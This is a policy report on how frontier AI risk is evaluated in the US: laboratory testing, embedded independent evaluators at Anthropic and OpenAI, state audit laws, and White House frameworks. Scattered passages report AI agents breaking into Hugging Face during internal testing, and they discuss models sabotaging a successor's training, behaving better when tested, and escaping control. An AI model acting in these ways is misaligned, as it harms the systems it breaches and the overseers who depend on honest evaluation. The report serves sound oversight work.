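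Speed is a further problem. The paper appeared 17 months after the announcement, and the researchers accept that nobody can repeat this kind of experiment for every new model. They propose one or more large studies, possibly by a consortium, to find the areas where AI helps. Researchers could then build automated tests of those areas for later models. Hands-on studies are still rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with novices and lists the Los Alamos pilot among the few earlier studies of this kind.

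### The laboratories' own AI risk groups

Los Alamos set up a group for this work in 2024, the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG). When OpenAI announced the biology study, it called the group the "AI Risks Technical Assessment Group" and quoted Nick Generous, a manager at Los Alamos, as saying that the group would lead the study. But none of the paper's four authors lists the group as an affiliation. Generous, one of the four, lists the laboratory's National Security AI Office.

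That office has also published a policy paper, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), which argues that the United States planned its current defense program before machines became so capable, and that the program cannot preserve national security by itself. The paper is about strategy and does not assess whether particular models are dangerous.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) mainly studies whether an attacker could fool, corrupt or break into AI systems that the government or infrastructure companies rely on. The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes two of the center's tools: Photon, which uses a supercomputer to probe models for weaknesses, and Lantern, a collection of attacks that researchers can try interactively. The center also tests AI cyber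 defenses on a simulated network and works on drones and satellite imagery. Oak Ridge calls it the nation's "premier" center of its kind, but the page gives no results for any named frontier model.

CAISER's work is valuable, but a model can resist every attack in Lantern and still give a terrorist useful advice. Livermore's AI testbed similarly checks whether models are secure and reliable enough for the energy industry. Of the publicly known laboratory work, the NNSA's red-teaming and the Los Alamos pilot come closest to testing what an attacker could do with a model.

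### Using AI and judging it

The laboratories also use AI themselves. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by bringing AI into all 17 laboratories. Within a month, the Energy Department had signed non-binding agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) also lists Anthropic as a partner.

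The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, describes a $5 billion program in which the two weapons laboratories will lead 13 projects. By October 2026 the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In July the department showed a video of a platform that gives researchers access to frontier models. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* quotes the narration: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Teams from 342 institutions were to get access.

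Suppose biologists at one of these laboratories conclude that a model on the platform gives dangerous help with pathogens. Their department chose to offer that model to hundreds of institutions, and its main web page on AI, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls Genesis "a defining moment in American history." The developer may also be giving the laboratory early access to new models. The biologists could feel some pressure to be certain before they speak, even if nobody orders them to keep quiet.

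The department's structure adds to the problem. The under secretary for science signed the agreement with Commerce in 2024, and Darío Gil, who now holds the equivalent post, also directs the Genesis Mission. The department's coordinator for the agreement came from its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which also helps to lead the governance of the department's own AI. Testing AI for nuclear risks is a little better protected, because the NNSA has its own under secretary. But the separation is far from complete, since the NNSA uses AI throughout its work on warheads and is developing classified AI for Genesis.

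Funding also favors using AI over testing it. The 2025 tax and spending law gave the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models", according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. The agreement with Commerce came with no money. In November 2026 Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Even if Gil is right, testing has to compete for the same scientists with Genesis, a presidential priority.

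Supporters of the partnerships make a good argument that people learn to judge AI by using it. The Los Alamos researchers discovered the red button problem because they watched people work with a model. The department says that the AI models it builds for nuclear nonproliferation are critical for assessing the nuclear risks of commercial models. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis teams had attacked and defended their own systems from the first day (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). CSIS adds that running frontier models on the laboratories' computers could help find faults in the nuclear stockpile and detect intrusions, though it also warns that the partnerships give foreign hackers more ways in. An office that did not work closely with AI would soon be testing outdated models with outdated methods.

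This reply is convincing about capability, but it doesn't settle who should supervise the testers. Gil's teams test whether someone can break into the Genesis platform, and they could do that well without checking whether a model on it helps people make weapons. Testers also don't need to report to the person whose program depends on the model. The department could let its scientists use AI as much as they like and still give the evaluation teams a separate budget and their own reporting line to the Secretary.

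The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, had a similar conflict of interest. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion was weakening regulation. The laboratories' conflict is milder because they do not regulate AI, although bills that would put AI evaluation in the department could make it worse. Universities and other agencies can repeat much of the unclassified work in biology and challenge results that seem too favorable, but almost everyone who could check the department's findings on nuclear weapons works for the department.

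## Universities, independent evaluators and auditors

Few tests of AI models require a security clearance, except those involving nuclear weapons, so people outside the government and the developers can check much of what both claim. University researchers usually work from outside the companies, using published material and ordinary accounts. Independent evaluators, which can be university groups, nonprofits or firms, test models they did not build, and since September 2026 a few of them have had desks inside the companies. All of them depend on developers' permission, although some states have started to require parts of this work by law.

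### What universities contribute

Universities supply many of the test methods that others use, such as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench, which the US and UK governments ran on Kimi K3. A published benchmark lets a second team rerun the test and check the first team's results for mistakes.

University researchers also collect information that developers would not otherwise put in one place. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research center on large AI models, records the company's answers to a long list of standard questions. One question is which of seven listed methods the developer uses to acquire training data. OpenAI's answer includes crawling the public internet and licensing data from other parties. Because the questions are standard, readers can compare companies and see which ones declined to answer. But the company writes the answers, and Stanford cannot inspect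 the data to check whether those answers are complete.

Universities train people for the other institutions and sometimes lend them staff, as Stanford lent Rob Reich to the Commerce center. Academics also do much of the work of combining scattered evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which shows officials where specialists agree and where they are guessing. No single company's safety document would show this. But a yearly synthesis goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

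### What holds them back

A professor who wants to study a frontier model normally gets the same product as any other customer. She cannot test a model the company has not released, and may not know it exists.

Limited access to computing also constrains academic researchers. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics shared computers and data for AI research of every kind. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version a year later, and AI companies provided some of the computing and model access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million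 a year from each company, nearly half the task force's annual estimate for the whole country's academics. The two sums pay for different things, but a university safety group would be competing with those companies for staff.

Researchers also take legal risks. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company could close the account or, in principle, sue. Prosecutors could consider charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under that law, but its policy does not bind companies. It is also unclear whether the policy covers a researcher looking for biased or dangerous answers rather than a security flaw.

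Scholars have therefore proposed a legal and technical safe harbor for good-faith research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers follow agreed rules, such as reporting a serious problem privately before publishing it. Either a lawsuit or a suspension can end a project. The Justice Department would extend its policy on security research to cover the same work. Some supporters want the government to require these promises, because few companies have made them voluntarily.

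A safe harbor can deal with most of the risk that criminals would claim to be researchers by protecting conduct rather than job titles, so that anyone who sells an exploit or uses it on a real target loses the protection. A more serious limit is that protection for questioning a public model would not give a biologist access to an unreleased one. A company's promise also cannot exempt researchers from the law, including the rules on Restricted Data and dangerous pathogens.

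### From a public account to a desk in the building

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on the kind of access it has.

| Access | What the evaluator works with | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | An ordinary account | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on | Abilities that the safeguards hide; everything unreleased |
| Published weights | The model itself, on the evaluator's own computers | What the model can do once someone removes its safeguards | How the developer trained it and uses it internally |
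| Testing before release | A nearly finished model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Dangerous abilities, in time to fix them | Trouble earlier in training or inside the company |
| Document review | The developer's full risk report and answers to questions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence that the developer left out |
| Internal data and interviews | Results for unreleased models, computing and staffing records | Trends inside the company, and disagreements among its staff | Records the evaluator did not know to ask for |
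| Embedded staff | A company laptop, an office and internal tools | Whether daily practice matches written policy | Anything outside the agreed scope, or too large to read |

Evaluators have done much of their work on nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. A model may do its worst damage while the company is still using it internally, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognize that it is being tested and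 behave better than usual. Apollo is an evaluator that was seeking embedded access at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about internal use is hard to dispute. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so examining the model just before release would have been too late to prevent it.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its draft both with and without redactions, which let the reviewers judge whether the public version gave a fair picture. Anthropic argued in the draft that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR conceded that its methods would not have stood up to a developer trying to game the review.

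In May 2026, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model users, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. A good academic referee makes the same sort of criticism, and METR needed little special access beyond the report itself to make it.

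### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next major project at Anthropic shows what more access can add. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could emerge faster than anyone can prepare for them.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). A small team studied test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

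The main calculation used Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

This figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. The index also covers only tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

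METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI help the company would have been working at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. In informal polls, employees put their own speedup at as much as 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to a whole company.

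An outsider could have made part of this estimate. The public safety document for one Anthropic model had reported a speedup of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The access was more valuable for checking what Anthropic had told the public than for making the estimate.

In its public risk report, issued in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of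 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

The public cannot check METR's own reasoning either. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the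 details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The worry about a road map is reasonable, but the secrecy does harm beyond this one report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can verify a company's books privately because other accountants agree on what correct books look like. Evaluators of loss of control are still working out what to measure, so they need to see and criticize one another's evidence. METR's assessment fits her argument, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Letting a few other evaluators read the full report under the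 same confidentiality rules would partly address the problem.

### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman also promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. McCandlish describes the study of research speed as separate from Anthropic's pledge, so the study does not fulfill that pledge.

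Anthropic was the first to give independent evaluators employee-level access. It announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had begun working with this access. Six of them received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

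Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top in October. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish, so Anthropic could keep a bad result in biology private.

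Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of settled practice, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading.

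If a model does something alarming in one of every 10,000 recorded sessions, a team that reads 1,000 sessions at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 30,000. Evaluators can search for suspicious sessions instead of sampling at random, and they can have AI systems do the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face breach did so during its six days on site, and warned that the AI agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

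OpenAI took longer and offered less. On September 22 it published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Under one principle, the company gets time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. That is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise use, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's own tests are poor. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

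| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Access and resources to be agreed; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline |
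| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

These projects are useful and the assessors are respected, but the assessors do not have employee-like access. Transluce, one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation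 exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company for voluntarily inviting credible critics but concludes that Altman has not kept his pledge.

### What a developer can withhold

The developer controls each of these arrangements and can narrow or end it. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is still within the organization. The committee will receive the complete findings, including those that Transluce cannot publish.

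Restrictions on conversations with staff are a particular difficulty, because employees can tell an evaluator which records to look for. If someone who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

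A dispute in October probably made such employees more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who are unsure what the rules allow may say nothing.

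Evaluators have tried to protect themselves by insisting on the right to disclose the limits of their evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can say publicly what it could not examine and report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. Transluce will list its requests and OpenAI's answers. A developer that refused every request would then look bad publicly. This protection works only if the company cares more about its reputation than about keeping the information secret, and readers who learn that a company withheld something still don't know what it was.

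Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, since an evaluator with deep access is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and ran up charges on public models, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but regards both incidents as near misses. These risks are a reason for secure laptops and background checks, but not for letting a company choose which of its employees an evaluator may interview.

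Even if evaluators had complete access, the developer would still decide whether to release a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a model's release. The White House Accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI both cite for these programs, is voluntary too.

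### What the states require

State law is the main way some of these checks could become mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves that purpose and covers cybersecurity, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Outsiders can judge the company against its published commitments, but the company writes those commitments itself, and outsiders cannot directly check whether its staff keep them.

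Illinois addresses that weakness with SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028. A developer can end an embedded pilot whenever it wants, but the audits are due every year, even in bad years. Companies replace their models so quickly, however, that a frontier model released in early 2027 may be obsolete before the first audit.

Auditors can readily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and described the results honestly. METR did this kind of work when it compared Anthropic's public and private reports, and it found something important. Without settled test methods, auditors will find it much harder to certify that a model is safe, and a law requiring them to do so would encourage confident statements based on little evidence.

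New York has relied more on public officials. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also creates an office to oversee these developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. But if the office works mostly from the companies' own disclosures, it will have the same problem as readers of Anthropic's public risk report, unless it can also see the evidence behind those disclosures.

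Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves, though neither became law that year. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage that their models caused. The danger was that developers would choose the most lenient certifier and injured people would bear the losses from its mistakes. The more modest AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

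An audit requirement and a register of auditors would work best together. Requiring audits creates demand for auditors, including bad ones, and a register would at least let a state remove those who approve whatever their clients submit.

### Who pays the auditor

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Evaluators have found several ways to deal with this, each with a drawback.

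METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. It accepts free model access and computing credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its *Featured Research* page says it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's work would be harder if a company withdrew them. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing and workspace. Donors can probably support a few projects like these, but annual audits of every large developer would cost much more and would have to continue after the donors lost interest.

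Accenture is a commercial example. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic's conditions are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend much on one client's fees, but it also has products to sell with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. There is a similar question about Goodfire's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and thinks its project looks a lot like contract work.

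An auditor chosen by its client can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose an audit pays $5 million a year, and the auditor thinks a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client for the next four years. The expected loss is $6 million (0.3 × 4 × $5 million), more than the annual fee. A larger fee does not help, because the expected loss grows with it. If the state assigned auditors for fixed terms and collected the money from developers, a harsh report would cost the auditor little or nothing.

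Voluntary rules make conflicts of interest easier to see, but they do not change who hires the auditor. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which limit how soon people can move between developers and evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its own conditions.

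The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questions whether a private market for AI assessment is the right approach. In comments on one developer's proposal for regulation, it notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and that a government-run system might be faster to build and more independent than a new industry of assessors. An auditor that lost one of so few clients would struggle to replace it. A government tester would not depend on clients, but the Commerce center's experience in 2026 suggests that it might face pressure from the White House.

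## Security agencies, the White House and testing before release

An AI company controls what evaluators working inside it can see. Since June 2026, the federal government has also had a voluntary process for testing unreleased models, which covers only their hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, makes the key decision. In the autumn, the White House added a safety pledge from six companies and a task force to advise the President.

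### What the June order does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a stronger draft on May 21, which is probably why some accounts give that date. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Newsday reports that Trump feared such a policy would weaken the country's technological lead. The signed order asks for at most 30 days of access to unreleased models. The draft asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

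Much of the order is about defending computers. Agencies had 30 days to prioritize protecting military, intelligence and civilian government systems. The Treasury Department had the same time to form, with AI companies and infrastructure operators, a clearinghouse that would find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. This helps explain why Treasury, which has no background in testing AI, has a leading role. Banks are obvious targets and would benefit from using a strong model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

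Section 3 of the order, on testing, gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. While doing so, they had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department, through NIST.

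The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting a shorter list of officials that does not include anyone from Commerce. Commerce, which houses the government's main AI testing center, therefore has a say in designing the benchmark but is not guaranteed one in the result. The order is also slightly ambiguous because, read literally, it has the director determine the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini take the director's authority to include individual models, which is probably how it works in practice.

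The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so accounts that call the review mandatory are wrong about the law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the review more defensibly as "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A developer that wants federal contracts and export licenses has good reason to cooperate. The exclusion only prevents officials from using this section as the basis for a licensing system, and the order leaves their powers under other laws intact. In the same month, the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

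### From first contact to release

Suppose a developer is training a model that it expects to be very good at hacking. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and utilities on March 31, 2027, and to the public on May 15.

| Stage | Who acts | Required or optional | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact, during training | Developer | Optional | What happens if the developer never makes contact |
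| Benchmark test | Government, with the developer's help | Optional for the developer | How the government gets the model for this test |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | NSA director | The director must consult other officials | Deadlines, retests and appeals |
| Government access, from March 1 at the earliest | Developer supplies the model | Optional | Which agencies use it, and what they look for |
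| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government | Optional | How they choose, and who has the last word |
| Release to partners, March 31 | Developer | Developer's decision | Whether a serious finding should delay it |
| Public release, May 15 | Developer | Developer's decision | Whether anyone tests changes made since March |

The order provides for access to covered frontier models (second row), but the NSA cannot know that a model is covered until someone has tested it. The agencies presumably dealt with this when they wrote the framework. The developer could run the benchmark, but a company without cleared staff would then have trouble taking part.

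The order places the 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Release to partners could come much earlier, and in this example the government could have the model for 75 days before the public does. The order does not specify when the 30 days would begin if a developer has no partners and releases its model straight to the public. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period.

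Retests could decide whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose the threshold were success on half of 40 hacking tasks, and a model solves such tasks 55% of the time. The model belongs above the threshold, but about 21% of the time it would solve 19 or fewer by chance. If the developer could submit four slightly different versions, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one fell below the threshold would be about 62%. The government would need a rule about which result counts.

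The order also makes no one responsible for acting on a bad result. If the NSA finds that the model can break into hospital networks, officials may share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate", but the developer can still release the model. The government could then try to impose an export control, or the White House could call the developer. An outsider could not sue to enforce the order, because it creates no legally enforceable rights.

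Even full cooperation might come too late for a danger that appears during internal testing, as in the Hugging Face breach. The 30 days of access are tied to a model's first release outside the company, although a developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered.

### Who covers biology and loss of control

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still stay below the threshold. Biden's 2023 order had a separate computing threshold for biological models, but Trump's has no equivalent.

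The 30-day limit also suits hacking tests better than biology tests. The US and UK testers published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, so a month should be long enough for an initial assessment of a model's hacking ability. The Los Alamos pilot took 17 months from announcement to paper. In 30 days, biologists could give a new model written tests, but they would have to rely on laboratory studies of earlier models.

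The order deals with loss of control only indirectly. A model needs some hacking skill to break out of a test environment or copy itself to other machines, so the models most able to escape will often be the ones that cross the cyber threshold. But a capability benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it would do the same thing unasked. To find that out, testers have to give the model a long task with an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does, and the order doesn't call for such tests.

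The Commerce center can test for biological risks under its voluntary agreements, and it may choose to work on loss of control. Under the White House Accord, developers handle the daily work on both risks and promise internal controls. The Super Intelligence Force has so far only commissioned a report that will cover both. No federal official has a public duty under these arrangements to decide, before release, whether a model is too dangerous in either respect, though the NSA's director must at least set a threshold for hacking.

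### The August framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on Saturday, August 1. The White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the following Monday and Tuesday, according to a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). His description closely follows the order, including a testing window of up to 30 days, trusted partners, confidentiality rules and a classified threshold. Goryachev also points out that the framework creates work inside companies that is not yet anyone's job, since somebody has to sign for what the company submits.

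The White House had still not published the framework by September 9, when a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is no public sign that he has done so since.

Developers are first unsure whether their models are covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems into risk tiers are public. A developer could estimate its computing use to determine whether it had to report under Biden's order, but it has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered under Trump's. The four companies at the August meetings may have had many of their questions answered there, but a smaller developer, or one that planned to publish its weights,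 would have less information. It would want to know whether asking for a designation commits it to anything, and whether the government will treat it differently if it doesn't ask.

### The White House Accord

In September the administration turned from government testing to what Trump called corporate "self-policing". On September 29, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, in the trade publication IAPP, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls are to monitor models in training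 and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The team fixes problems with the controls, and both the team and the auditor report to the committee.

The controls go further than the June order because they cover biological and chemical threats and apply during training, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have caused much of the known trouble. A company that took them seriously would notice a misbehaving model long before the NSA could. But according to Crowell & Moring's summary, the reports go only to the board, not to the government or the public.

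Under the schedule that the signatories and the administration set on December 3, auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company should have its auditor by December 31, and is also to announce by then a process for putting the controls in place. But the companies have until January 31, 2027 to prepare minimum internal standards, according to CNA. The auditors could help write the standards in the meantime, but they would then be judging their own work.

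The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust suits because competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A voluntary accord with the President does not protect the companies from such suits, but Congress could write an exemption into a statute. The accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

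President Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, in July and September 2023. Crowell & Moring notes that models are now much more powerful and that breaches by AI agents have increased concern about safety. The accord's six signatories do not include some important companies, such as Microsoft, which agreed in May to let the Commerce center test its models. The many businesses that build products on other companies' models have not signed either, although the signatories claim to speak for those "training and deploying frontier models".

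### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce or Energy departments, which have done most of the government's publicly known work on testing models.

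Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which gives the task force at least one link to the agencies that designed the June tests. Clayton was also to join Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, in running a working group on the accord.

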